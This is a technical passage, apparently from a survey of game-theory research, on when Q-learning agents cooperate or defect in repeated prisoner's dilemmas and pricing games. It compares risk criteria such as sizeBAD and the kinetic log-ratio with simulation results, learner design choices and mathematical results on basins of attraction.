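| 48 | 0.95 | 3% | 64% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 0% |

Two learners that both use win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in exactly half the rounds. With R = 48 they average 36.5 points a round, which is better than the 25 from constant mutual defection but well short of the 48 from constant mutual cooperation. The pair is never in equilibrium, because when both are due to cooperate, either could defect and collect 50 instead of 48, and the next round would be mutual defection anyway. The learners fail to discover this because of how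 their Q-tables develop together during training.

Cooperation at R = 48 falls from 66% to 60% when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 because this strategy's share rises from 56% to 64%. The strategy also explains most of the difference between the learners and people in those two games, where only 3% of the learners always defect, about the same as the estimated share of people (0% at δ = 0.9 and 3% at δ = 0.95). The explanation is different at R = 40, where many more learners than people always defect (43% compared with 5% at δ = 0.9, and 23% compared with 3% at δ = 0.95).

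The share of learners that always defect is therefore a better guide than the cooperation rate to whether learners escape the defecting equilibrium. This share is below half in every game with a sizeBAD of 0.16 or less, and at least two-thirds in every game with a sizeBAD of 0.22 or more. The dividing line between 0.16 and 0.22 is still lower than the one for people, but much closer to it than 0.06 is. Ranking the games by this share also matches their ranking by sizeBAD slightly better than ranking them by cooperation rate does, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

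People who cooperate in these games use different strategies from the Q-learners. In the four new games, Kasberger and colleagues estimated that strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim trigger families account for 83% to 95% of human play, and that people don't use win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift at all. They also formally tested and rejected the hypothesis that the learners chose only from the strategies people use, except in the least favourable games, where nearly every learner always defects.

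### Varying the sucker's payoff

Schaefer simulated Q-learners in games where S does vary. He rescaled the payoffs so that P = 0 and T = 1, which turns the game with R = 40 into one with R = 0.6 and S = −0.52. He took ten values of R and ten of δ, all between 0.525 and 0.975, and combined each pair with 15 values of S. For both the constant exploration rate ε and the learning rate α, he used the same ten values from 0.01 to 0.1. That gives 150,000 combinations of game and learner. He ran each combination 100 times, with a million rounds per run.

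On his scale, the existence threshold is 1−R. R and δ are both above 0.5, so a cooperative equilibrium exists in all of these games. The existence threshold therefore cannot explain any of the defection he found.

Schaefer classed pairs of learners as cooperative based on the strategies he read from their final tables, not on how often they cooperated. A pair qualified if mutual defection would not last forever once it began and neither player would receive the sucker's payoff more than half the time in the long run, whatever state they started from. In most qualifying pairs, both players always cooperate, both use win-stay-lose-shift, or both alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as two win-shift-lose-shift players do.

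Two learners that play grim trigger do not count as cooperative, because they never return to cooperation after a defection. Excluding them is reasonable when learners keep exploring, but the classification still counts a pair that defects every second round as cooperative. Schaefer reports that he could not find a similarly clear pattern when he included unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger, so his results apply only to cooperation that resumes after mistakes.

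### The kinetic log-ratio

Schaefer used the index mentioned earlier, which he calls the kinetic log-ratio, to predict where cooperative pairs appear. It compares the heights of the two sides of a hill whose top is at sizeBAD. He took the name from physics, where a ball rolling down a taller slope gains more kinetic energy.

The first step is to find the steepness of the hill. Write b for sizeBAD and x for the share of the population that plays grim trigger. The payoff advantage of grim trigger over always defect rises in a straight line with x and is zero at x = b, so replicator dynamics change the share at a speed proportional to

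x(1−x)(x−b).

This speed is the steepness of the hill at x. Adding up the steepness from the top to each end gives the two heights, apart from a factor they share:

height on the defection side = b³(2−b)/12

height on the cooperation side = (1−b)³(1+b)/12.

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, b is 0.27 and the heights are 0.0029 and 0.0410. The cooperation side is about 14.3 times as high.

The second step is to divide this ratio by δ/(1−δ), which is 3 in the example, and take the natural logarithm. The result is ln(14.3/3), or 1.56. In general,

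kinetic log-ratio = ln[(1−b)³(1+b) / (b³(2−b))] − ln[δ/(1−δ)].

In the simulations, cooperative pairs began to appear at about the point where the kinetic log-ratio reached ln(K·ε). K is a constant that depends on the learning rate, and Schaefer chose its value for each learning rate to fit the simulations. He calls the line where the log-ratio equals ln(K·ε) the frontier between cooperation and defection. He does not derive it from theory, and he describes his approach as exploratory.

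The formulas above show that the ratio of the heights depends only on b, so the heights contain no information that sizeBAD leaves out, although Schaefer argues that they do. The kinetic log-ratio is therefore a function of sizeBAD and δ. It adds a cut-off for sizeBAD that becomes stricter as δ rises. Without the learner's correction, the cut-off is 0.5 at δ = 0.5, the same as for risk dominance. Solving the frontier equation for sizeBAD gives the cut-offs at higher values of δ, both without the correction and for two of the learners Schaefer simulated.

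| δ | No correction | α = ε = 0.01 | α = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The cooperative region varies much more between learners than between values of δ. At δ = 0.9, a game with a sizeBAD of 0.2 is well inside the region for a learner that updates slowly and rarely explores, but well outside it for one whose learning and exploration rates are both ten times higher.

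### How well the frontier fits

The frontier was sharpest in games that comfortably satisfied the existence condition, where the share of cooperative pairs rose abruptly as the kinetic log-ratio passed the predicted value. In games that only just satisfied the condition, the rise was gradual and the results varied more. At low learning rates, some of these games produced high cooperation where defection was predicted. Starting the learners with pessimistic tables lowered cooperation everywhere but left the frontier in about the same place.

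Schaefer also compared his frontier with the line where sizeBAD equals 0.5. He fixed R at 0.775 and then at 0.975, set α and ε to 0.01, and ran learners at 1,369 combinations of δ and S for each value of R. As S fell, the learners went from cooperating to defecting, though the existence threshold stayed the same. This is evidence, which the twelve games above could not provide, that the danger of cooperating alone matters in itself for Q-learners too.

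His frontier followed the boundary between cooperation and defection more closely than the sizeBAD line did. But the frontier had an advantage, because he had fitted its constant to simulations of the same kind of learner, whereas the sizeBAD line's value of 0.5 was not fitted. A fairer comparison would use a single cut-off for sizeBAD, fitted in the same way. The frontier is itself a cut-off for sizeBAD that varies with δ, and he did not test how much that variation helps.

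The fit is also approximate. When Schaefer estimated K, the typical gap between the predicted and observed frontiers was 1.1 to 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. At δ = 0.9, an error of that size would lower the uncorrected cut-off from 0.31 to about 0.22 or raise it to about 0.41.

### From learners back to people

Schaefer then asked whether the conditions that lead Q-learners to cooperate also lead people to cooperate. He used 24 games from the data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, all with a cooperative equilibrium, and measured how often people cooperated in the first round of their seventh supergame. The correlation between this rate and the share of Q-learner pairs that cooperated was above 0.8 and remained so as people gained more experience, though fewer experiments lasted that long.

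The learners in this comparison did not play the same 24 games as people. For each game, Schaefer averaged the 100 simulation results closest to it on two measures, the kinetic log-ratio and the distance from the existence condition. He adjusted the learners' log-ratios for exploration and assumed that people need no adjustment. The correlation therefore shows that the combination of these two measures that best describes learners also ranks the games well by how much people cooperate. It is weaker evidence that learners and people behave alike in any particular game.

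The two indices disagree on only one of the 24 games. It has the payoffs of game C in the earlier table from Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo's experiment, but with δ = 0.875, and 30% of people cooperated. Its sizeBAD is 0.35, so risk dominance favours cooperation, but its kinetic log-ratio is −0.29, which slightly favours defection. Schaefer counts the low cooperation rate in favour of his index, but acknowledges that one game cannot settle the matter. Another game in the same experiment weakens this support. It has game D's payoffs and the same δ, and only 35% of people cooperated even though both indices favour cooperation.

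The twelve games that Kasberger and colleagues studied provide another check on the kinetic log-ratio, the index derived from simulated learners. Ranking the games by the uncorrected log-ratio, with the game that has no cooperative equilibrium last, gives a rank correlation of 0.972 for people and 0.937 for Q-learners. Ranking them by sizeBAD alone gives 0.930 and 0.965. In this small sample, the log-ratio describes people slightly better than sizeBAD does, and Q-learners slightly worse.

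Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, who also worked on the experiments with larger groups described earlier, studied the same connection in a 2024 working paper, *Lab to algorithms: Predicting AIs with humans, and vice versa*. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the paper uses sizeBAD to test which equilibrium Q-learners select, and it also finds that cooperation falls as sizeBAD rises. Its learners have two internal states instead of the four in a one-round memory, so the relationship does not depend on that design. The amount of cooperation still varies with the design, and is higher when learners update only the action they took.

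### A criterion built on a strategy the learners do not use

SizeBAD assumes that a player chooses between grim trigger and always defect. Always defect is common among the learners, but no learner finished with grim trigger in the baseline simulations. Kasberger and colleagues found large numbers of learners using grim trigger only when they drew the learners' opponents from a group of ten. Schaefer found pairs of learners that both used grim trigger, but they appeared in noticeable numbers on the side of the frontier where his index predicts defection.

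An obvious remedy is to recalculate the basin with a cooperative strategy that the learners do use. Win-stay-lose-shift is the natural candidate. The confidence it requires, worked out earlier for a few games, is in general

(P−S) / [(P−S) + R(1+δ) − T − δP],

or 1 if R(1+δ) is less than T + δP. Ranking the twelve games by this number gives a rank correlation with the learners' cooperation of only 0.723, compared with 0.965 for sizeBAD. At R = 32 and δ = 0.95, the new measure is 1, so nobody should cooperate, yet the learners did so 38% of the time. It also rates R = 48 with δ = 0.5 as more favourable than R = 40 with δ = 0.95 (0.58 against 0.75). The learners cooperated 3% of the time in the first game and 55% in the second.

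The criterion thus works better with a strategy the learners do not use than with one they do. This may be because the quantities in sizeBAD affect a Q-learner's table whatever strategy it settles on. The table entry reached under lasting mutual cooperation is higher than the one reached under lasting mutual defection by (R−P)/(1−δ), the quantity that determines the order of the twelve games. The loss from cooperating alone, P−S, enters the table whenever a learner tries cooperating with a defector.

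On this view, grim trigger matters only because it leads to a formula that combines the right quantities. The explanation is still incomplete because it leaves out how small the basin has to be before learners cooperate. Schaefer's results suggest that the payoffs and δ alone do not determine this, since his cut-off at δ = 0.9 ranges from 0.40 to 0.07 depending on how fast the learners update and how much they explore.

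## How the design of the learner changes the result

The risk criteria don't account for a learner's own settings, so any effect of those settings limits what the criteria can predict. Kasberger and colleagues varied the settings in their twelve games and found large effects. Some settings only change how small the basin has to be before learners cooperate, while others produce cooperation that depends little on the basin.

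### Exploration and memory

Kasberger and colleagues made exploration fade more slowly, so that random choices alone take a learner to each entry in its own table about 1,000 times instead of about 20. These learners still act at random half the time after 67,000 rounds, while the baseline learners reach that level after 1,300. The results table covers the seven games in which the baseline learners cooperated more than 3% of the time. Its last column adds a second round of memory.

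| R | δ | sizeBAD | Baseline | 1,000 random visits | 1,000 random visits, two-round memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 31% | 27% | 3% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 38% | 8% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 39% | 20% | 17% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 66% | 81% | 100% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 97% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 60% | 91% | 100% |

More exploration lowered cooperation in the first four games and raised it in the last three. The average over all twelve games rose only from 25% to 26%, so it doesn't show either effect. With more exploration, cooperation rose almost in a single step, somewhere between a sizeBAD of 0.09 and 0.06, rather than gradually. At R = 40 and R = 48 with δ = 0.95, these learners cooperated slightly more than people do.

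Games with a smaller sizeBAD still mostly produce more cooperation. The game with R = 48 and δ = 0.75 is an exception when agents remember one round, since it produces more cooperation than two games with a smaller sizeBAD. This exception disappears when agents remember two rounds.

The extra exploration also changes how learners cooperate. In the four games with the smallest basins, win-stay-lose-shift becomes the most common strategy once each entry gets at least 100 random visits. But at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, 92% of the heavily exploring learners always defect. Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium at that reward for any discount factor, so a learner that tests it thoroughly should find that defecting yields a higher return.

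Kasberger and colleagues ran another version in which exploration never fell below 5%. Cooperation was 74% to 92% in the three most favourable games, 16% at R = 48 and δ = 0.75, and at most 3% in the rest. Exploration also faded much more slowly than in the baseline, with the equivalent of about 450 random visits per entry, so this run does not isolate the effect of the 5% floor.

Longer memory without the extra exploration makes little difference. A learner that remembers one round has eight entries to fill, one that remembers two has 32, and one that remembers three has 128. At 20 random visits per entry, cooperation averaged 3 points lower with two rounds of memory than with one, and 7 points lower with three.

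### Learning rates and starting tables

In the four games with the smallest basins, about 70% of learners with a learning rate (α) of 0.05 ended up always defecting, compared with about 20% at higher rates. But at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, cooperation rose from about 16% at α = 0.05 to about 39% at 0.15, then fell to about 20% at 0.25.

The starting tables are a likely reason for the defection at low learning rates. Every entry starts below what a player would get from being exploited forever. After 20 updates, an entry still retains 36% of its starting value at α = 0.05, compared with 4% at α = 0.15. A slow learner may therefore stop exploring while its estimates for rarely tried actions are still far too low. Kasberger and colleagues varied the starting tables only at α = 0.15, so they did not test this explanation.

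Schaefer's results seem to point the other way, since his cooperative region was much larger for learners with α = 0.01 than for learners with α = 0.1. But their exploration rates also differed tenfold, and they kept exploring for a million rounds, which gives even a slow learner time to correct its table.

At α = 0.15, five other ways of setting the table's starting values changed cooperation by at most about four percentage points in ten of the twelve games. The exceptions were the games with R = 40 and R = 48 at δ = 0.95. When every entry started at the highest value the game allows, cooperation rose from 55% to 71% at R = 40 and from 60% to 75% at R = 48.

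### Changing partners

Unlike people in the laboratory, the baseline learners never change partners. Kasberger and colleagues made the learners' conditions more like the laboratory's in two steps. First, they kept the pairs together but divided play into supergames that ended at random, and cooperation stayed about the same. Then they drew partners at random from a group of ten after each supergame, and cooperation fell below 10% in every game except R = 40 and R = 48 at δ = 0.95.

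Those are the two games with the smallest sizeBAD, so the ranking holds, but the cut-off is far stricter. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, where sizeBAD is 0.06, pairs of learners that stayed together cooperated 66% of the time, while people, who also changed partners, cooperated 89%. The gap between people and learners is therefore widest when both play under similar conditions.

Changing partners also makes grim trigger the main cooperative strategy, while win-shift-lose-shift disappears. Two fixed partners can drift into a pattern that works only between them, and new partners break it up. This is a more likely reason for the change than the fresh start that a new supergame gives two grim-trigger players after a defection. Fresh starts cannot be the whole explanation, because the pairs that stayed together also got them and rarely learned grim trigger.

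Training also took longer in the larger groups, because all ten learners had to converge. Kasberger and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the difference.

In a sense, these learners come closest to the assumptions behind sizeBAD, because they meet partners drawn from a population and use grim trigger when they cooperate. Even so, they cooperate only when sizeBAD is below roughly 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 that risk dominance allows.

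### Cooperation without an equilibrium

A Q-learner with no memory has just two entries in its Q-table, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It cannot punish a defection or reward cooperation, because it cannot base its choice on earlier moves. Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium between two such learners, but they can still spend most of their time cooperating.

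In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain how the learner's design changes the result. In their game, two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8.

This example uses those payoffs with α = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learners give no weight to the future, so each entry is a running average of the payoffs from an action. Both learners have been cooperating, but a few lucky trials of defection have just raised A's estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating.

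| Round | A's estimates (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500, 3.520 | 3.500, 3.480 | A defects, B cooperates | 3.8 and 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.500, 3.534 | 3.415, 3.480 | both defect | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 3.500, 3.457 | 3.415, 3.406 | both cooperate | 3.6 each |

In the first round, A exploits B, which lowers B's estimate for cooperating, so B defects in the second. Mutual defection then gives such a low payoff that both learners' estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating do not change in that round because neither learner cooperated. Those estimates still mostly reflect the payoff from mutual cooperation, so both learners return to cooperating together. Occasional experiments with defection then earn 3.8 and slowly raise the estimate for defecting again, and the cycle repeats.

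The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each learner's payoff depends on both learners' moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". As a result, neither learns how much it loses by cooperating against an opponent that keeps defecting.

Coupling fails if the learners explore enough to keep both estimates up to date. For a version of the process in continuous time, with identical starting tables, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that lasting cooperation is possible only when the exploration rate ε is below

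1 − √[(2−g)/g].

At g = 1.8, the limit is two-thirds, far above the rates of 0.1 or less that researchers usually choose. Below the limit, the starting tables determine whether a pair ends up cooperating or defecting. With unequal starting tables, the process becomes chaotic, but simulated learners still go through similar cycles.

The fraction (2−g)/g equals this game's existence threshold, δ_SPE = (T−R)/(T−P), so the condition for coupling is (1−ε)² > δ_SPE, where (1−ε)² is the chance that neither learner explores in a given round. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if the discount factor exceeds the same threshold, but the discount factor is not part of the coupling condition. Changing g changes every payoff except P, and δ_RD moves along with δ_SPE, so this result does not show that the existence threshold is the better criterion.

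Kasberger and colleagues also cite Arthur Dolgopolov's 2024 article *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* as evidence that learners can cooperate without memory.

### Getting stuck in defection

Memoryless learners that start out defecting have a harder time learning to cooperate. If each explores at a rate of 0.1, it cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds, so both cooperate at once in only one round in 400. A learner that cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff and becomes less likely to try again.

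Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, describes play as switching between long stretches without cooperation, which he calls traps, and phases in which the learners repeatedly return to cooperation. Random shocks to payoffs make cooperation harder to sustain. Shocks that hit each learner separately are especially harmful because leaving a trap requires both learners to move together.

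He then lets each learner's owner add a fixed bonus to the estimated value of one action whenever the learner chooses a move. A bonus for cooperating can lower the owner's earnings, since the learner will sometimes cooperate when defecting would have earned more. But it also makes traps rarer and shorter, which can help enough that owners who care only about their own earnings choose it. The bonus cannot be too large, because an ordinary Q-learner would learn to exploit an opponent that always cooperates. Owners who choose their learners' settings strategically may therefore get more cooperation than simulations of standard learners suggest.

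### How win-shift-lose-shift survives

Win-shift-lose-shift is the strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection. Either learner would gain by defecting when the other is about to cooperate, but outdated estimates also explain why the strategy can last.

Kasberger and colleagues start from two learners that defect in every state. If both come to prefer cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, each gets R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of the 25 for mutual defection, which reinforces the change. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they both defect in the next round and the pattern repeats.

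For the pattern to last, cooperating after mutual defection must keep the higher estimate. Write Q(CC, D) for a learner's estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, and Q(DC, D) for its estimate for defecting after a round in which it alone defected. Cooperating leads to R now and the first of these values next. Defecting leads to 50 now and the second value next. The pattern therefore survives if

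δ · [Q(CC, D) − Q(DC, D)] > 50 − R.

If the estimates were accurate, the two values would be equal, since both learners defect after either kind of round, and the condition would fail at every R below 50. But learners that move in step almost never reach the state in which only one has defected, so the estimate for that state can stay close to its value from when both always defected, which is 250 at δ = 0.9. The table compares the gap required for the pattern at this δ with the gap the outdated estimate would create.

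| R | Gap needed | Gap with an outdated estimate | Learners using the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.0 | 33 | 0% |
| 40 | 11.1 | 71 | 7% |
| 48 | 2.2 | 109 | 56% |

At R = 48, the learner could correct 98% of the error without breaking the pattern, but at R = 32, correcting 40% would break it. This is consistent with the strategy being common at R = 48, the highest reward, where defecting on a cooperator gains only two points.

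Win-shift-lose-shift becomes less common when learners explore more, because they then visit the neglected state more often. It remains common when they have longer memory. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, about two-thirds of learners with two rounds of memory use a version of it, as do 70% of those with three.

### Learning from the action not taken

If a Q-learner has the payoff table and observes the other player's move, it can calculate the payoff it would have received from the action it did not take, and update the Q-values of both actions. Economists call this synchronous learning, and they call the standard method, which updates only the Q-value of the action taken, asynchronous learning.

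In the pool game at g = 1.8, defecting yields 0.2 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. If a memoryless learner updates both entries with α = 0.05, defection's lead over cooperation moves 5% of the way towards 0.2 every round. Once defection is ahead, it stays ahead, so the cycles cannot start. Banchio and Mantegazza proved this more generally for games in which one action is always best.

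*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) reports the same contrast in a simulated market. Two sellers offered identical goods that cost 2 to produce, and buyers would pay up to 10. When the sellers' programs gave no weight to future profits, synchronous learners' prices quickly settled just above cost, while asynchronous learners' prices settled well above it.

When Asker and colleagues let asynchronous learners experiment for twice as long as they normally took to converge, prices fell only somewhat. Prices fell much further when they told the programs that demand does not rise with price, which let the programs rule out some of their mistaken estimates. This matters for real sellers, who rarely know exactly what they would have earned at another price but usually know that raising it would not increase demand.

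When the programs remembered the previous prices and cared about future profits, prices were lower with synchronous learning than with asynchronous learning but still above the competitive level. Some of the remaining gap came from the threat of lower profits after a price cut, which is what sustains cooperation in an equilibrium. Synchronous learning removes errors about the current payoff, but it does not remove this threat.

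Updating both actions in the states the learners reach may also leave some errors in place. In the account of win-shift-lose-shift above, the outdated estimate belongs to a state that the learners hardly ever reach, so these updates would not correct it.

### More sellers and other algorithms

In the 2020 pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pairs of Q-learners kept prices above the competitive level. Later market studies show how much such results depend on the number of sellers and the type of program.

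Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared Q-learners with people in the same market at δ = 0.95. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 buyers would each pay up to 4. With two sellers, prices were higher when both were Q-learners than when either was a person, and mixed markets were similar to all-human ones. With three sellers, replacing one person with a Q-learner made the market more competitive. Prices could rise again as more sellers used Q-learners, and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced.

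Q-learners colluded more than people in Werner's two-seller markets, but cooperated less than people in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline. The choice of learner probably explains part of the difference. Werner simulated 10,000 combinations of α and exploration schedule, and picked the learner with the best combined score for profit and resistance to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners cooperated more than people only when δ was high and they explored extensively. The most successful learners in Werner's markets also used win-stay-lose-shift.

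His market also shows why a third seller makes collusion harder. When all sellers charge 4, each earns 120 if there are two of them and 80 if there are three. A seller who undercuts the others by charging 3 earns 180 in either case. If the punishment is a return to the competitive price of 1, the existence threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.63. Collusion is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.95.

In Asker and colleagues' markets, five asynchronous learners that ignored the future showed little tendency to price above the competitive level. The version of sizeBAD for larger groups would predict a result in this direction, but coupling would also weaken, since more learners would have to move together.

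Other types of program often reach the competitive outcome even with two sellers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that, in two standard market models, "mean-based" algorithms that see only the profit from the price they chose converge to prices at or near the competitive level. Mean-based algorithms almost never choose an action whose average payoff has been clearly worse than another's. The proof does not cover Q-learners with a constant learning rate, which give more weight to recent payoffs than to old ones.

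The main exception in the simulations was an algorithm called upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action it has rarely tried, then picks the action with the highest total. Prices stayed high when a few sellers all used the same version. They fell to the competitive level when sellers used different algorithms, and were much closer to that level when there were more than three sellers.

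The same article reports a 2024 study by Douglas and colleagues, in which upper-confidence-bound programs always learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while programs that explored at random never did. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm makes no random choices, so two identical copies with the same history always make the same move. Their estimates therefore include only the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, never the temptation or sucker's payoff, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff of the two.

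### Which changes break the ranking

For Q-learners that remember at least one round, changing the design mostly moves the cut-off. The three games with a sizeBAD of 0.06 or less had the most cooperation at both levels of exploration, with one, two or three rounds of memory, and with all six kinds of starting table. SizeBAD is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two games is more favourable to cooperation for a given learner of this kind, but predicting how much that learner will cooperate requires first measuring its cut-off.

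S never varied in these checks, so they do not show that learners of every design respond to the danger of cooperating alone. The evidence for that still comes mainly from Schaefer's simulations.

For memoryless learners, the risk criteria fail even to rank games correctly. In the pool game with g = 1.5, no cooperative equilibrium exists at δ = 0.2 and sizeBAD is 1, while at δ = 0.9 sizeBAD is 0.06. The criteria place these two games near opposite ends of the scale, yet Banchio and Mantegazza's condition allows lasting cooperation in both whenever the exploration rate is below 42%. Identical upper-confidence-bound programs depart even further from the criteria, because they would cooperate in both games however bad the sucker's payoff became.

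## What mathematics says about where learners end up

SizeBAD ranks games well for Q-learners that remember at least one round, but simulations alone cannot explain why, or where a particular learner's cut-off lies. Some mathematicians have studied the basins of the learning rules directly to find which starting points lead to cooperation and which to defection. Two Q-learners with a one-round memory have sixteen table entries that all affect one another, so most exact results are for simpler learners.

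### A folk theorem for learners

According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any pair of payoffs in equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a version for players who learn. For any of these pairs, if the players are patient enough and remember enough rounds, some equilibrium comes as close to those payoffs as required. Two Q-learners will, with high probability, keep preferring that equilibrium's moves forever if every entry in their tables starts close to its equilibrium value and each entry's learning rate starts small and shrinks with every visit. The result also holds for several rules that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, including gradient learning and a form of replicator dynamics.

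The equilibrium has to be strict, meaning that any deviation makes a player worse off. In each state, one action is then worth more than the other, and small errors in the table of values do not change which one that is. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player facing grim trigger should value cooperation 35 points above defection after mutual cooperation, and 13 points below it after any other outcome. A player facing always defect should value defection 13 points above cooperation in every state. Both equilibria are strict, so learners that start near either one tend to stay there.

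The theorem therefore shows that Q-learners can sustain cooperation, but not how often they will reach it. For grim trigger, the theorem's condition is the existence threshold, which does not depend on S. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that the relative size of an equilibrium's basin could indicate how likely learners are to reach it, but they leave measuring basins to later work.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) and *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in symmetric two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2022) derive which pairs of strategies are stable for learners that remember one round. Of the 256 possible pairs, only the three mentioned earlier can be equilibria: both players always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay-lose-shift. With negligible exploration,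 S does not affect whether any of these pairs is an equilibrium, so it can affect only which of the three the learners reach.

### Measuring the basin of grim trigger

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, calculated basins for a learner simple enough to analyse. The learner can tell only whether both players cooperated in the last round or at least one defected. That leaves four strategies: always defect, grim trigger, always cooperate, and "anti-grim trigger", which defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. The learner cannot play win-stay-lose-shift, which responds differently to mutual defection than to only one player defecting.

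The learners keep their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds while each estimates what every action is worth against the other's current strategy. They use Expected SARSA, which is like Q-learning but values the next situation by what the learner will actually do there, including random moves, instead of by its best action. When the batch ends, each learner moves the table it acts on part of the way towards the new estimates or, with some probability, leaves it unchanged. Martucci and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games that includes this one, such learners reach an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as required if the batches are long enough.

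Suppose first that learners jump all the way to the new estimates. The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to any of the other three strategies is always defect. If the starting tables are random, all 16 pairs of strategies are equally likely:

- In one pair, both learners play grim trigger, and they stay there.
- In nine pairs, neither does, and they end up defecting.
- In six pairs, exactly one does. If that learner is the first to update alone, it switches to always defect and both end up defecting. If the other one is, it switches to grim trigger and they end up cooperating. The two cases are equally likely.

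The basin of grim trigger is therefore 1/16 + 6/16 × 1/2, or 1/4, in every game where both equilibria exist. With little exploration, the basin jumps from zero to this size as δ passes the existence threshold and then doesn't change with R, S or δ, so sizeBAD has no influence on these learners.

Moving only part of the way changes the size of the basin but not the equilibria. Martucci and colleagues proved that the basin's size stays between 1/16 and 3/4 for any step size. The lower bound comes from the only pair certain to end in grim trigger, in which both learners already play it. The upper bound comes from the four pairs that always end in defection, in which each learner plays either always defect or anti-grim trigger.

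### A race between two tables

A small example shows how gradual updating affects the outcome. With R = 40, δ = 0.75 and negligible exploration, learner A always defects and learner B plays grim trigger. Both defect after any defection and have good reason to continue, so only their table entries for the state after mutual cooperation matter. Suppose that in this state A values defecting 60 points above cooperating, and B values cooperating 40 points above defecting.

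A faces grim trigger, so its table moves towards a 35-point lead for cooperating. B faces always defect, so its table moves towards a 13-point lead for defecting. If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the leads after n updates are

A's lead for defecting = 95 × 0.9ⁿ − 35

B's lead for cooperating = 53 × 0.9ⁿ − 13.

A's lead disappears at the tenth update, whereas B's would last until the fourteenth. A therefore switches to grim trigger first, which gives B a reason to keep cooperating, and the pair reaches the cooperative equilibrium. If δ is 0.5 instead, A's table moves towards a lead of only 5 points for cooperating. A would then need 25 updates to switch, so B stops cooperating first.

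The two numbers that decide the race are the ones that make up sizeBAD: the loss from cooperating with a defector and the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player. Martucci and colleagues assume that all starting leads within the possible range are equally likely. When the steps are very small and exploration is negligible, their formula for the chance that such a mixed pair ends in grim trigger becomes

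1 − loss/(2 × gain) if the gain is larger than the loss,

gain/(2 × loss) if it is smaller.

The chance exceeds one half exactly when sizeBAD is below one half, which is when grim trigger risk-dominates always defect. Martucci and colleagues do not mention this connection, but it follows from their formulas. The learners hold no beliefs about each other. The gain and the loss matter because they determine how quickly each table changes its preferred action.

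The table shows the results of their formulas for six of the games in the same limit. The last column gives the bounds on the whole basin, averaged over all 16 starting pairs.

| R | δ | sizeBAD | Mixed pair ends in grim trigger | Basin of grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 12% | 12% to 52% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 19% | 17% to 53% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 69% | 29% to 62% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 81% | 27% to 63% |
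| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 90% | 34% to 66% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 99% | 36% to 68% |

In the last four games, even the lower bound is above the 25% for learners that jump all the way, so small steps must enlarge the basin of grim trigger. In the first two games, small steps might shrink it. S also matters. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, lowering S from 12 to −25 leaves the existence threshold unchanged, but it reduces the mixed pair's chance from 81% to 35% and lowers the range for the whole basin to 23–56%. The whole basin changes less because several starting pairs lead to the same equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

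The exact percentages for mixed pairs depend on how the starting leads are distributed. If the table entries are equally likely to take any value, small leads become more common than large ones, and the 81% falls to 78%. The chance still passes one half at the same point.

Martucci and colleagues checked their results with 2,000 simulated runs for each combination of settings. The formula for mixed pairs remained a good approximation for steps of up to about half the distance. In one favourable game, very small steps made the basin of grim trigger nearly 150% larger than 1/4. Because the learners were given exact estimates, the simulations do not show how errors from shorter batches would change the basins.

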